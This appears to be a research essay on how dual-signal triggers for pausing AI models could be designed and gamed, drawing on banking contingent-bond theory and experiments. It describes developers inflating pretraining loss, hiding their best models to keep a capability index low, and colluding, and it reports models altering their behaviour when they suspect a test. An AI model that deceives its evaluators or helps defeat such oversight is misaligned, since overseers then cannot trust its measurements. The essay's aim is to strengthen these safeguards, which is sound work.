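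Research on banking crises has compared using one warning sign with using two. Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018), looked for signs that had preceded at least two thirds of past crises. One was an unusually high debt service ratio, the share of income that households and firms spend on repaying debt. Alone, it predicted 68% of 28 crises and gave false alarms in about 15% of normal periods. When the researchers also required property prices to be far above trend, the combined sign predicted 67% of crises and gave false alarms in about 8% of normal periods.

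Keeping detection almost unchanged required a looser condition on debt. The debt service ratio had to be 1.8 percentage points above its long-run average when used alone, but only 0.4 points above it in the combined sign. A regulator that adds an index without loosening the developer threshold would not get this benefit.

The result is encouraging for dual triggers, but crises are rare, and the researchers tested their thresholds on the same crises they had used to choose them. Debt and property prices in one country are also both signs of the same boom, so the study doesn't cover a danger that only one of the signals can detect.

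A second signal does not always help. *Optimising classification of Parkinson's disease* reports that, at a detection rate of 80%, adding a sleep questionnaire to a smell test reduced false positives slightly, from 3.6% to 3.0%. At a detection rate of 90%, false positives rose from 6.4% to 6.7%. The smell test was already good, and the questionnaire added little. Shared errors were not the problem, because the results of the different tests were almost uncorrelated.

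### Why a score can beat two cut-offs

A dual trigger records only whether each signal is above its threshold, not by how much. With the example's original thresholds of 1.28, it would pause a model with readings of 1.3 on both signals, but not one with an index reading of 1.2 and a developer reading of 4.0, which is far above the average for dangerous models.

Likelihood ratios show why this is a mistake. A reading's likelihood ratio is its probability if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. When two signals are independent, their ratios multiply. If all dangers are shared across the industry, the first model's readings are about 860 times as likely if it is dangerous as if it is safe, and the second model's are only 1.1 times as likely. Since 2% of all models are dangerous, the first has about a 95% chance of being dangerous and the second about a 2% chance.

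The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, among all rules with the same false-alarm rate, acting whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed level detects the most dangers. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* applies the lemma to pairs of medical tests. It recommends combining them into one risk score, using logistic regression to estimate the probability of disease from both results.

For independent, normally distributed signals with equal spread among safe and dangerous models, the best score is a weighted sum:

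score = w₁ × developer reading + w₂ × index reading

Each weight is the gap between the dangerous and safe averages divided by the variance, so a signal that separates the two groups more clearly gets more weight. The weights are equal in the example. A score that catches 81% of dangers has a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or 3 false pauses, compared with 10 for the dual trigger and 45 for the strict single signal. With 10 false pauses, the same number as the dual trigger, the score would miss only 2 dangers.

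The best score changes if some dangers occur at one developer alone. Let L₁ and L₂ be the likelihood ratios of the developer signal and the index. If half the dangers are of this kind and leave the index as it would be in safe conditions, the combined ratio is

L₁ × (½ + ½ × L₂)

However low the index goes, this cannot fall below half of L₁, so a quiet index should at most halve the odds of danger implied by the developer's own signal. A dual trigger, however, lets a quiet index block the pause completely. A developer reading of 4.0 should lead to a pause even if the index shows nothing, because the odds would still be about 11 to 1 that the model was dangerous.

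The weights are hard to set. A hospital can estimate them from thousands of patients whose true condition later became known, but no such record exists for dangerous AI models. Any weights chosen now would be guesses, and developers could dispute them. Two fixed cut-offs are easier to explain and check. Aldasoro and colleagues prefer simple indicators because complicated ones can fit past data too closely and policymakers tend to ignore signals they do not understand. A regulator could still adopt a crude version of the score by adding an exception for extreme developer readings.

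### The later of two dates

A trigger that needs both signals starts a pause only when both are above their thresholds. If the developer signal crosses at time t₁ and the index at time t₂, and both stay above, the pause begins at the later of the two times. A pause that counts as correct in the table may therefore still be late.

Requiring both signals can delay a pause even if the index is no slower on average than the other signal. Suppose each signal is equally likely to cross its threshold at any time in the six months after the danger arises. One signal takes three months on average, but the later of two independent signals takes four. Measurement adds more time, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model's time horizon and an index requires figures for several developers.

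The effect of a six-month wait depends partly on how fast AI is improving. According to METR (2026), the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, models would progress from five-hour tasks to nine-hour ones during a six-month wait. Progress then seemed to accelerate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a jump from about 5 hours to about 12 between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. If that pace had continued, the horizon would have grown from 5 hours to about 41 in six months.

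The faster figure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true improvement could have been tiny or enormous. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. This is a problem for any trigger, because poorer measurement makes delay more likely at a time when faster progress makes it more harmful.

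*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Internal data from OpenAI and Google showed models completing much shorter tasks in real research work than the trends implied. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's trend gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

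If Naam is right, models would improve less during a six-month wait, but the wait could still be harmful because a model that is already dangerous does damage for as long as it remains available. In the earlier example, where a developer's safeguards let through 1,000 dangerous requests a month, a six-month delay would let through 6,000 more.

In a historical simulation, a dual trigger was accurate but late. *What's the Contingency?* (Allen and Tang, 2014) proposed a contingent bond that would convert only when risk was high across the financial system and the individual firm contributed heavily to it. The paper applied this rule to US financial firms between 1990 and 2012. More than 97% of the conversions fell within a recession or the six months before or after one, so few were false by this generous standard.

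The timing was less impressive. Bonds issued by Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers would have converted in November 2007, months before those firms collapsed. But those of most major banks would have converted only in November 2008, after Lehman's failure had spread panic. The bonds of the insurer AIG, which needed a huge government rescue, would never have converted.

Allen and Tang also tried looser thresholds. The original setting produced 1,452 conversions, about 34 of them outside the recession periods. A looser setting produced 8,143, with about 1,400 outside those periods, and the loosest produced 10,997, with about 2,300 outside. These results probably make the rule look better than it would have performed in practice, because Allen and Tang set its thresholds using data that included the 2008 crisis.

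The two signals may also be high at different times. In the banking study, property prices often stopped rising shortly before a crisis. A rule that required high debt and high property prices at the same time would have switched off just when it was needed, so Aldasoro and colleagues counted property prices as high if they had been high at any point in the previous three years. An AI rule that used incident rates might need a similar look-back period, because those rates can fall again after a bad month. A look-back period would matter less for an index of the best capability scores so far, which does not fall.

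### How costly is a missed pause?

In banking, McDonald considers a missed conversion much more serious than a needless one, because a bank that needs capital may be unable to raise it elsewhere during a crisis. After a needless conversion, a healthy bank can buy back the new shares, which it could fund by issuing new contingent bonds. This costs some fees, but the bank doesn't need to hurry, because the extra equity does the public no obvious harm.

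McDonald gives no ratio, and admits that a proper comparison would need a theory of how much capital banks should hold. No quantitative theory explains why the right level is 8% rather than 15%. Allen and Tang put more weight on needless conversions, since conversion in their design is meant to impose losses on shareholders.

The obvious reason to fear a missed AI pause is the size of the possible harm. Amodei has warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose a missed pause led to $300 billion of damage. The dual trigger would then be worthwhile only if a false pause cost more than about $6 billion at a break-even ratio of 49, or more than about $70 billion at a ratio of 4.

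But most missed pauses might not lead to disaster. Other safeguards could hold, or the developer could fix the danger before anyone exploited it. If only one missed pause in 100 caused $300 billion of damage, a missed pause would cost $3 billion on average. That is only three times the assumed $1 billion cost of a false pause, and the dual trigger would be better in every row of the table. Which trigger is better therefore depends on the probability of disaster as well as its size, and nobody has good estimates of either for AI. Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, could be far larger and impossible to reverse, so even a very small probability of one could outweigh many false pauses.

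False pauses do harm beyond lost revenue. Customers, perhaps including researchers who rely on the product for medical work, lose access to it, and some may move permanently to a competitor. Repeated false alarms could also persuade politicians to abolish the trigger, which would lead to missed pauses later. A false pause might do fairly little harm, though, if it were short and applied to every competitor at once.

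The developer bears much of the loss from a false pause, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed one. A company choosing its own trigger would therefore tend to give too little weight to missed pauses and favor a second condition more than the public should.

Aldasoro and colleagues faced a similar problem, because there have been too few banking crises to establish the relative harm of missed crises and false alarms. They set a minimum detection rate, two thirds for a red warning and 90% for an amber one, and chose the thresholds that gave the lowest ratio of false alarms to correct predictions. An AI regulator could do the same without agreeing on how much harm a catastrophe would do. The dual trigger in the worked example would not meet a 90% minimum at its original thresholds. With looser thresholds, it would cut false pauses from 98 to 30 if every danger were shared and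 the signals erred independently. If half the dangers arose at one developer, however, the developer signal alone would work better.

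## Who could game a two-signal trigger

The error rates in the worked example assume honest measurement, but people who would gain from a pause, or from preventing one, have a reason to interfere with the signals. The fourth premise of the case for a dual trigger is that anyone who interferes would want to fire the trigger rather than block it. McDonald's bond raises the same issue, because its holders may profit by forcing a conversion.

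### How a bondholder could force a conversion

A trader can briefly push a share price down by selling heavily. McDonald writes that academics generally doubt that this is profitable by itself, because the trader has to buy the shares back later, which pushes the price up again. A contingent bond can make it profitable, because the trader also gains when the bond converts.

Suppose the index is already below its trigger and the bank's shares trade at $51, just above their trigger of $50. A trader owns a $1,000 bond that converts into 20 shares. The trader sells enough shares to push the price down to $49, and the bond converts. When the price recovers to $51, the 20 shares are worth $1,020, a gain of 2%. Someone with $50 million of these bonds would gain $1 million, so the scheme would pay if moving the price cost less than that.

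McDonald's bond converts into a fixed 20 shares, which limits the trader's gain to 2% however far the price falls. If the bond instead converted into $1,000 worth of shares at the current price, as Flannery's does, a lower price would give the trader more shares. Pushing the price to $48 would yield 20.83 shares, worth about $1,062 after the recovery, and pushing it to $47 would yield 21.28 shares, worth about $1,085.

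The contract could also convert the bond into fewer shares, which McDonald calls conversion at a premium. With 19 shares, the trader would end up with $969 and lose $31. Forcing a conversion would be profitable only if the shares were really worth more than $52.63, so the trader would have to push the price down by at least 5%, which is more expensive and easier to notice. Bondholders would then want to keep the price up to avoid conversion, but this is harder because they would have to do so until the bond matured. However, other researchers have shown that if a bond with a share-price trigger converts into shares worth more or less than its face value, the share price may have no single stable value.

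The index gives bondholders something else to manipulate. Suppose the share price has fallen to $20, the index is just above its trigger of 90, and the bond matures in a few days. The holder will receive $1,000 if the index stays above 90 but only $400 in shares if it falls below. But a broad index is difficult to hold up because no single share moves it much. If a bank makes up 2% of the index, a 10% rise in its share price lifts the index by only 0.2%.

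McDonald would make this even harder by averaging the index over several days. With a 20-day average, a trader would have to lift the index by 20 points on one day to raise the average by one point. But averaging delays genuine conversions. If the index dropped from 100 to 80 and stayed there, the average would not fall below 90 until the eleventh day. McDonald also suggests retiring the bonds gradually and at random as they approach maturity, so that less money depends on the last few days.

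It is hard to tell how often such manipulation happens. McDonald cites a study which found that on the day options expire, share prices tend to cluster around the prices named in the option contracts. The study partly attributes this to manipulation by professional traders, but there are other explanations.

### Firing takes two signals, blocking takes one

An AI pause rule can also attract two kinds of manipulation. Someone may try to fire it when there is no danger, or to block it when there is. Under a dual trigger, these have different costs:

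cost of firing = cost of raising the developer signal + cost of raising the index

cost of blocking = cost of holding down whichever signal is cheaper to hold down

If a trigger uses only the developer signal, gaming it costs only what it takes to move that signal. The following table uses invented figures. Raising the developer signal costs $10 million, and raising the index costs $100 million. Holding the developer signal down costs $1 million if the developer runs the tests alone and $30 million if outsiders watch them.

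| Aim and circumstances | Developer signal only | Dual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, with both signals low | $10 million | $110 million |
| Fire, with the index already high | $10 million | $10 million |
| Block, with self-testing and an index that costs $50 million to hold down | $1 million | $1 million |
| Block, with outside testing and an index that costs $5 million to hold down | $30 million | $5 million |

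The dual trigger makes a false pause much harder to cause, but only while the index is below its threshold. After that, a manipulator needs to move only the developer signal, just as the trader in McDonald's example needs to move only the share price. Triggering both signals also takes the combined effort of triggering each one only if they do not rely on the same benchmark.

Adding the index never makes the trigger harder to block, because a developer can ignore the index and hold down its own signal, as it would under a single trigger. It makes blocking easier if the index is easier to hold down than the developer's own signal. The fourth premise therefore has to be true of the people who can move the signals, and whether it is depends on what each of them wants.

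### Which way each party would push

Most developers would want to block a pause of their own models, and they have better ways to do it than a bank has to block a conversion. A bank could try to raise its share price by buying back shares, but McDonald notes that buyback announcements usually move the price by only a few percent. Investors might also read the purchase as a sign of trouble, and supervisors could forbid it. An AI developer, by contrast, chooses many of its own tests and decides how hard to look for dangerous abilities.

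The best evidence that this matters is Anthropic's explanation that it changed its policy because burdensome thresholds had discouraged it from declaring them crossed. Williams and Freund report this as the company's justification, not their own finding, and Anthropic had an interest in making the change look reasonable. But the explanation is plausible, and few companies would want to admit to such an incentive.

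Anthropic's old exit clause let it lower its safeguards if a rival was reckless. Williams and Freund also think that using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, even if they added a lot. An industry condition in a pause rule would create a similar problem, because a developer that could no longer dispute its own test results could still dispute how dangerous the rest of the industry was.

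Developers have some reason to report high scores, because strong models attract customers. This incentive makes it harder for them to understate the ability of a model already on sale, which anyone can test. It is a weaker check on measures that customers never see, such as how much misbehavior a company's monitors miss.

Rivals would often like a competitor to pause if they could continue themselves. They might inflate a count of incidents by submitting false reports. Publishing a real flaw in the competitor's safeguards would not be gaming, because it would reveal a real danger. To fire a dual trigger, rivals would also have to raise the index, for instance by tuning their own models to its benchmarks. That might set off their own pause, unless the developer signal measured something else that they did well on, such as monitoring. A rival has far more influence over an index of three or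 four AI companies than a bank has over a broad financial index. Campaigners who want a pause for its own sake could also submit false reports, but they have no models they could use to raise the index.

Investors could try to cause a pause or prevent one. A developer's shareholders would usually lose from a pause, but a trader who had bet against the shares would gain. Suppose a trader has bet $300 million against a company, and a pause would cut its share price by 5%. The trader would make $15 million, enough to cover the $10 million cost of raising the developer signal but not the $110 million cost of raising both. The dual trigger works best against this kind of manipulator, who can't easily influence a whole industry.

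Regulators also face pressure in both directions. An official who would take the blame for a disaster may favor an early pause, while a government that wants its companies to stay ahead may favor none. McDonald's automatic conversion spares regulators this pressure. An automatic rule would help less in AI because benchmarks, unlike share prices, have to be replaced as they stop being useful, and whoever replaces them can push the index up or down each time.

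The model can also affect the result without any instruction from its developer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and reports that a recent model usually considered whether it was being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the developer signal will be too low, and so will the index if rivals' models do the same.

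The size of this effect is unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each test transcript. In 43% of transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But as cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The figure is a reason to distrust a reassuring result, but it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

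The premise therefore holds for traders and for many rivals and critics, but not for the developer. This is a serious weakness because the developer has the strongest motive to interfere with its own signal and the best access to it.

### How to make a model look weaker

Pretraining loss is a good example because it looks objective. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that a company could change its training to worsen the loss figure without weakening the model, so it could evade a loss limit with almost no downside. Larsen and colleagues agree that companies could game the measure, but think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

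Their example of a model that never uses the letter "Z" works because a token's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and this loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. If the model gives every "Z" a probability of exactly zero, a single "Z" in the test text makes its average loss infinite, however well it predicts everything else.

Auditors would notice that at once, but a smaller distortion could be enough. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.69 and the limit is 0.70. The developer trains the model to give one token in every hundred a hundredth of the probability it otherwise would. The loss on each of those tokens rises by ln 100, or about 4.6, which adds 0.046 to the average. The reported loss is then about 0.74, which is above the limit and therefore permitted. At the pace of OpenAI's progress before February 2026, a real improvement of that size would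 have taken about two years.

The developer could also divide text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Measuring loss per character would prevent this trick but not the previous one.

It may be unclear what counts as gaming. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, instead of predicting only the next token. This could worsen the standard loss figure, but the company might have good technical reasons for the change, so an auditor would have to judge the company's motives as well as check its mathematics.

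A misleadingly low loss is harder to produce than a misleadingly high one. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model that predicts new text very well must have learned a great deal, whereas poor predictions may come from a weak model or from a strong one that its developer has distorted. The main exception is a model that has trained on the test text. It is therefore fairly hard to fire a trigger by faking a low loss, but easier to block one by raising the loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, at a fixed loss, openly available models have improved about half as fast as the best openly available models overall, so a limit on loss would leave room for progress even if nobody gamed it.

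### Holding down the index

A company can keep a capability index low by not releasing its best model. Suppose Google's pause depends on another developer reaching 153 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and OpenAI has released a model that scores 152 but has an unreleased one that scores 156. If the index covers only released models, OpenAI's score stays at 152 and Google does not have to pause, even if Google's own signal is above the threshold.

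Such gaps exist. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, on charts that Anthropic published in December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. The gap alone is not evidence of gaming, since a company may hold a model back for safety or further testing. But whatever the reason, an index limited to released models would have understated what the industry could do.

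Keeping a model from the public reduces the risk that customers will misuse it, so a lower index reading is partly correct. But the company can still use the model internally and may be able to release it at short notice. If the index is meant to show when dangerous capabilities have spread across the industry, it should include unreleased models.

Several companies could also hold the index down together. Suppose each developer's index leaves out its own score and combines the scores of its three rivals. The number of rivals needed to move it depends on the formula:

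| Score used as the index | Rivals needed to hold it down if all three are above the threshold | Rivals needed to push it up if all three are below |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Three | One |
| Median | Two | Two |
| Lowest | One | Three |
| Average | One, with a large enough change | One, with a large enough change |

Using the highest score protects best against blocking, which is the more likely aim, but a single rival, or an error in a single rival's score, can raise the index. A median would be much safer if the industry had a hundred frontier developers, although with only three rivals, two of them can control it.

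Each company's index leaves out its own score, so a company that hides its ability lowers its rivals' indexes but not its own. Two companies might therefore agree to hide their abilities to lower each other's indexes. If the developer signal is also a capability score, they may not need an agreement, because each company would have its own reason to understate its models, which would also lower everyone else's index.

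Collusion would be hard to prove, because two companies that delay their best models to keep the index below its threshold would look much like two that delay them for safety reasons. Investigators would need internal documents to tell the difference, and the companies might have both motives.

### What would make gaming harder

Any countermeasure has to protect both signals, because someone who wants to block a pause will hold down whichever is cheaper. In the last row of the cost table, raising the cost of holding down the developer signal from $30 million to $100 million would not make a pause more expensive to block, since the index could still be held down for $5 million.

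Embedded evaluators are the most promising remedy because they could protect both signals. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants outside auditors inside AI companies to check measurements of models that nobody else can access. Larsen and colleagues suggest that, to check loss, such auditors might read the training code and data for distortions, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had deliberately hidden. If the model's loss fell sharply after a little training, the original figure would look suspicious.

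Working inside the company matters because an ordinary reviewer depends on what the company chooses to provide. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. But the risk report relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including the company's tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Such a reviewer can find contradictions in the evidence but may never learn of an unfavorable test the company leaves out.

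Similar arrangements are spreading. Apollo Research, which published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), has announced a pilot with OpenAI that is meant to lead to embedded evaluations. A dual trigger, though, would need evaluators inside every company whose models count toward the index. A company that refused to admit them could still lower its rivals' indexes by concealing its best model.

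Averaging is much less useful against developers than against traders. It works well against brief manipulation, but a company can withhold a model for months or permanently change how it measures loss. Averaging would also delay warranted pauses. If an index's monthly reading jumped from 150 to 156 and stayed there, its six-month average would not exceed a threshold of 153 until the fourth month.

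Secret test sets make a model's score harder to inflate because companies can't train on the questions, but they do less to stop a company from lowering the score. A developer that wants a poor loss figure can make its model worse at predicting a common kind of word without knowing which passages the test contains. The test set also has to be large enough to give reliable results, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its set of unseen text is small.

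An index compiled by outsiders would stop companies from choosing a convenient formula, but outsiders can measure only the models they have access to. The November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR covers public models, so it could not have corrected for stronger models that companies had withheld. An outside index would therefore work best with figures from embedded evaluators, who could confidentially supply each company's best score. The organization running the index could then publish only the combined result.

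The rule could also treat a missing reading as a high one. McDonald suggests that a contingent bond's contract could require conversion if markets close and no share price is available. Similarly, if a developer refused to let anyone test its best internal model, the rule could assume that the model was above the threshold. Hiding a model would then make a pause more likely. This would not catch a developer that submitted a distorted score, so inspections would also be necessary.

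Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party would notice the worst gaming and that the industry could amend the standard over time. That seems realistic, but someone would need the power to reject a reading that technically complies with the rule. Developers would challenge such decisions, as investors did when the Swiss supervisor wrote down Credit Suisse's bonds. A trigger that nobody can overrule avoids these disputes but leaves every loophole open until the next revision.

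McDonald's conversion premium makes manipulation less profitable, whereas these checks try to detect it. The equivalent for a developer would be a less expensive pause, perhaps one that was short or covered only the riskiest features. Companies would have less reason to hide that they had crossed a threshold, but a pause that removes the temptation may also be too weak to contain a serious danger.

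## How expecting a pause changes the signals

A trigger can distort its own signals even if nobody cheats. When people expect a pause, investors change what they will pay for a company's shares, and developers may change what they train and when they release it. The signal then reflects the expected response as well as the danger. Finance researchers have studied this feedback closely in contingent bonds, because the share price triggers a conversion that in turn changes the value of the shares.

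### When no share price fits, or two do

Suppose a bank has one share outstanding. Tomorrow it must repay 80 to ordinary lenders and 10 on a contingent bond, which converts if the share price is 7 or less. Everyone knows the bank's assets are worth 96.

In McDonald's version of this example, the bond converts into one share, and investors turn out to be wrong whichever outcome they expect. If they expect conversion, each share is worth 8, because two shares will divide the 16 left after the ordinary debt. That is above the trigger, so the bond does not convert. If they expect no conversion, the single share is worth 6, because the bank still owes 10 on the bond. That is below the trigger, so the bond must convert.

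Now suppose the assets are worth 98 and the bond converts into two shares. If investors expect conversion, the share price is 6 and the bond converts. If they don't, the share price is 8 and the bond remains debt. Either belief turns out to be correct if enough investors hold it.

| Assets | Shares on conversion | Price if investors expect conversion | Price if they do not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
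| 96 | 1 | (96 − 80) / 2 = 8 | 96 − 80 − 10 = 6 | Neither belief holds |
| 98 | 2 | (98 − 80) / 3 = 6 | 98 − 80 − 10 = 8 | Both beliefs hold |

This happens because conversion transfers value between the debt holder and the existing shareholder. If the debt of 10 converts into one share, worth 7 at the trigger price, the existing shareholder gains and the price rises back above the trigger. If it converts into two shares, worth 14, the existing shareholder loses and the price falls through the trigger.

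Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*, worked out when this happens. Without conversion, the share price in the example is above 7 only if assets exceed 97, which is 80 + 10 + 7. With conversion into m shares, the price is 7 or less only if assets are at most 80 + 7 × (1 + m), which is 94 for one share and 101 for two. The one-share bond therefore has no consistent price when assets are between 94 and 97, and the two-share bond has two consistent prices when assets are between 97 and 101. There is exactly one consistent price at every asset level only if 7m equals 10, which means converting the bond into about 1.43 shares.

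McDonald describes two other ways to get a single price. One is to vary the number of shares so that bondholders always receive shares worth exactly 10. With assets of 96, the price would be 6 and they would get 1.67 shares. But, as with Flannery's bond, this increases the reward for pushing the price down. The other, which Pennacchi suggested, is to base the trigger on the combined value of the shares and the contingent bond. With the same assets, this value is 16 whatever investors expect, because conversion only changes how shareholders and bondholders divide it. This works only if all the claims involved have observable market prices.

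### How general the problem is

The number of shares that is a fair exchange for a bond on its last day may be wrong on earlier days. In one of Sundaresan and Wang's examples, a bond with a face value of 10 converts into two shares at a trigger price of 5, which is fair when the bond falls due. But the bank may not be able to repay in full, so the bond is worth only 5.83 today. Two shares, worth 10 at the trigger price, are then too many, and today's share price could be either 6.67 or 4.17.

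Sundaresan and Wang concluded that a single price requires conversion to transfer no value, whenever it occurs. This is hard to write into a contract because the right number of shares would change with the value of the bond. It would also prevent conversion from punishing shareholders, which many supporters of contingent bonds want it to do to discourage risky banking. In a simulated bank where conversion did transfer value, the total value of the shares could be anywhere from 5.86 to 6.46 for every 100 of assets.

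Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error in Sundaresan and Wang's 2015 proof. The theorem was too strict, since the no-transfer condition has to hold only at the moment of conversion. If trading is continuous and asset values never jump, terms that penalize shareholders can still produce a single price. Glasserman and Nouri reached the same conclusion independently.

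A simplified version of the two-share bond, with no repayment date, shows why. Suppose the bank's assets are falling gradually and traders expect no conversion until they reach 97. The share price would be 7 just before conversion and 5.67 after it. Nobody would pay 7 for a share about to lose a fifth of its value, so the price would fall to 7 earlier, while assets were still above 97. The same argument applies at that higher level, and at every level up to 101, where a share is worth 7 both before and after conversion. The bond therefore converts at 101, so it would already have converted by the time the bank's assets gradually fell to 98.

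The one-share bond, which favors shareholders, is harder. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2015), in *A Reexamination of Contingent Convertibles with Stock Price Triggers*, attribute the missing price mainly to the fixed repayment date. On the day before repayment, the bond is worth about 10 if it does not convert, so exchanging it for a share worth 7 transfers value to shareholders. A bond with no repayment date might be worth only 8 when conversion is likely. With assets of 96, the share price would then be 96 − 80 − 8 = 8, which is consistent with the bond not having converted yet. They find that such bonds have a single price under most realistic conditions. By one count, 57.5% of the 187 contingent bonds that banks issued between September 2009 and March 2015 had no repayment date.

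These results depend on continuous trading, but exchanges sometimes close or suspend trading in some shares during a crisis. If a bank's assets dropped from 102 to 98 while the market was closed, the two-share bond could again have two prices when trading resumed. *Market-Triggered Contingent Capital with Incomplete Information* (Berg and Schliephake, 2024) therefore answers "yes and no" to whether the earlier papers solved the problem.

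Their own solution uses a global game, a model in which each person has slightly different information about the same facts. Each trader receives a private, imperfect estimate of the bank's assets. Traders with very high estimates will buy and those with very low estimates will sell, regardless of what others do. Those in between must consider what traders with slightly different estimates will do, and this reasoning can lead to a single asset value below which the bond always converts. That value is higher than the trigger alone would imply, because each trader also worries that others will sell.

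This works only if traders' private information is precise relative to public information and the bond does not convert into too many shares. A very accurate public signal can bring back two possible outcomes because everyone can coordinate on it. A widely published index of AI danger would be such a signal. Its accuracy would make it useful to regulators but could also make companies react more similarly.

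The index condition in McDonald's bond should reduce the problem when the industry is doing well. If everyone is sure the index will stay above its trigger, the bond can't convert and the bank's shares have only one possible price. In a financial crisis, the index condition is already met and the bond works like one with a single trigger.

### Acting on a price that already includes the action

A regulator who reads prices faces a related problem, which Bond, Goldstein and Prescott analyzed in 2010. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) gives an example. The regulator wants to intervene only if a bank's shares would otherwise be worth less than $5, and intervention adds $2 to their value. A price of $5.50 could then mean that the shares are worth $3.50 without intervention and investors expect it, or that they are worth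 $5.50 without intervention and investors expect none. The regulator cannot tell which, so investors cannot predict what the regulator will do, and no set of prices is consistent.

In theory, this problem doesn't arise when intervention lowers the value of the shares, because a lower price always means a weaker bank. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott also showed that a prediction market could solve the problem when intervention raises the value. Traders would buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if the regulator intervenes. Suppose the share price is $6. If a ticket costs 95 cents, investors expect help, and the shares would be worth about $4 without it. If a ticket costs 5 cents, the shares would be worth about $6 without help.

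Davis and colleagues tested these ideas on 424 students in 34 laboratory sessions. In each round, ten traders bought and sold an asset for 110 seconds. Its basic value was between $2 and $8 in laboratory money, and it was worth 60 cents less to four of the traders, which gave them a reason to sell. Each trader knew what the asset was worth to them but not which group they were in. In some sessions, a median price below $5 caused an automatic conversion, which raised or lowered the asset's value by $2. In others, three more students acted as regulators, who saw the median price and earned money for correct decisions.

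When there was no possibility of conversion, prices were typically within 14 to 28 cents of the basic value. With a conversion rule, mistakes were common near the threshold:

| Rule | Effect of conversion | Basic value | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Adds $2 | $4.40–4.99 | 58% |
| Automatic | Subtracts $2 | $5.00–5.59 | 67% |
| Regulator | Adds $2 | $5.00–5.59 | 50% |
| Regulator | Subtracts $2 | $5.00–5.59 | 45% |

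The errors in the first row were missed conversions, because the expected gain kept the price above $5. The errors in the other rows were all needless conversions. In the second row, traders who feared a conversion sold at low prices and so caused it.

Regulators also made mistakes further from the threshold, where the automatic rule was nearly always right. A prediction market made prices more accurate, but not in the most difficult range, where the basic value was between $5.00 and $5.59. In that range, tickets cost an average of 52 cents if conversion raised the asset's value and 62 cents if it lowered it. The 52-cent price was little better than chance, and the 62-cent price implied the wrong outcome.

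Davis and Prescott (2017) ran a second experiment with 18 sessions and 234 volunteers. Regulators did better than the automatic rule when conversion lowered the asset's value, and worse when conversion raised it. In one version, each regulator had a 50% chance of learning the asset's basic value directly. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018), traders tended to behave as if regulators always knew this value, which caused many errors when regulators did not. Regulators who could pay to wait for better information waited too often.

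An AI regulator with private evidence from evaluators could cause similar confusion, since companies would be guessing what it knew. The experiments used one asset and one price, so they are only indirect evidence about a dual trigger. They support the theoretical concern about readings near a threshold, and suggest that a price trigger can work well when readings are far from the threshold.

### An index that depends on one firm

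An index condition can create its own feedback. McDonald imagines a bank so large that the industry index would fall below its trigger if and only if that bank failed. The bank's share price has already met the other condition, and converting its bond would save the bank. If investors expect conversion, the index stays above its trigger and the bond does not convert. If they expect no conversion, they expect the bank to fail, so the index falls below its trigger and the bond converts.

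In the example, neither expectation comes true, as with the one-share bond, although McDonald calls this a case of multiple equilibria. The underlying fault is that the index indicates danger only if the remedy will not work.

This situation could be common in an industry with only a few leading developers. Suppose one developer has a dangerous model and the industry index counts severe incidents. If the developer paused, there would be no incidents, the index would stay low, and the rule would not require the pause. If the developer carried on, incidents would raise the index and the rule would then require a pause. Since an AI index responds to events, not just expectations, the pause would in practice come late.

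Leaving the leading developer out of its own index might not help. Suppose its rivals' median capability score is 150 and the threshold is 153. The median stays at 150 if the leading developer holds its model back, but rises to 154 within a few months if it releases the model, because rivals can study it and train on its answers. The index then crosses the threshold only after the release that the pause should have prevented. A better index would estimate what rivals could do if the release went ahead, although developers could easily dispute that forecast.

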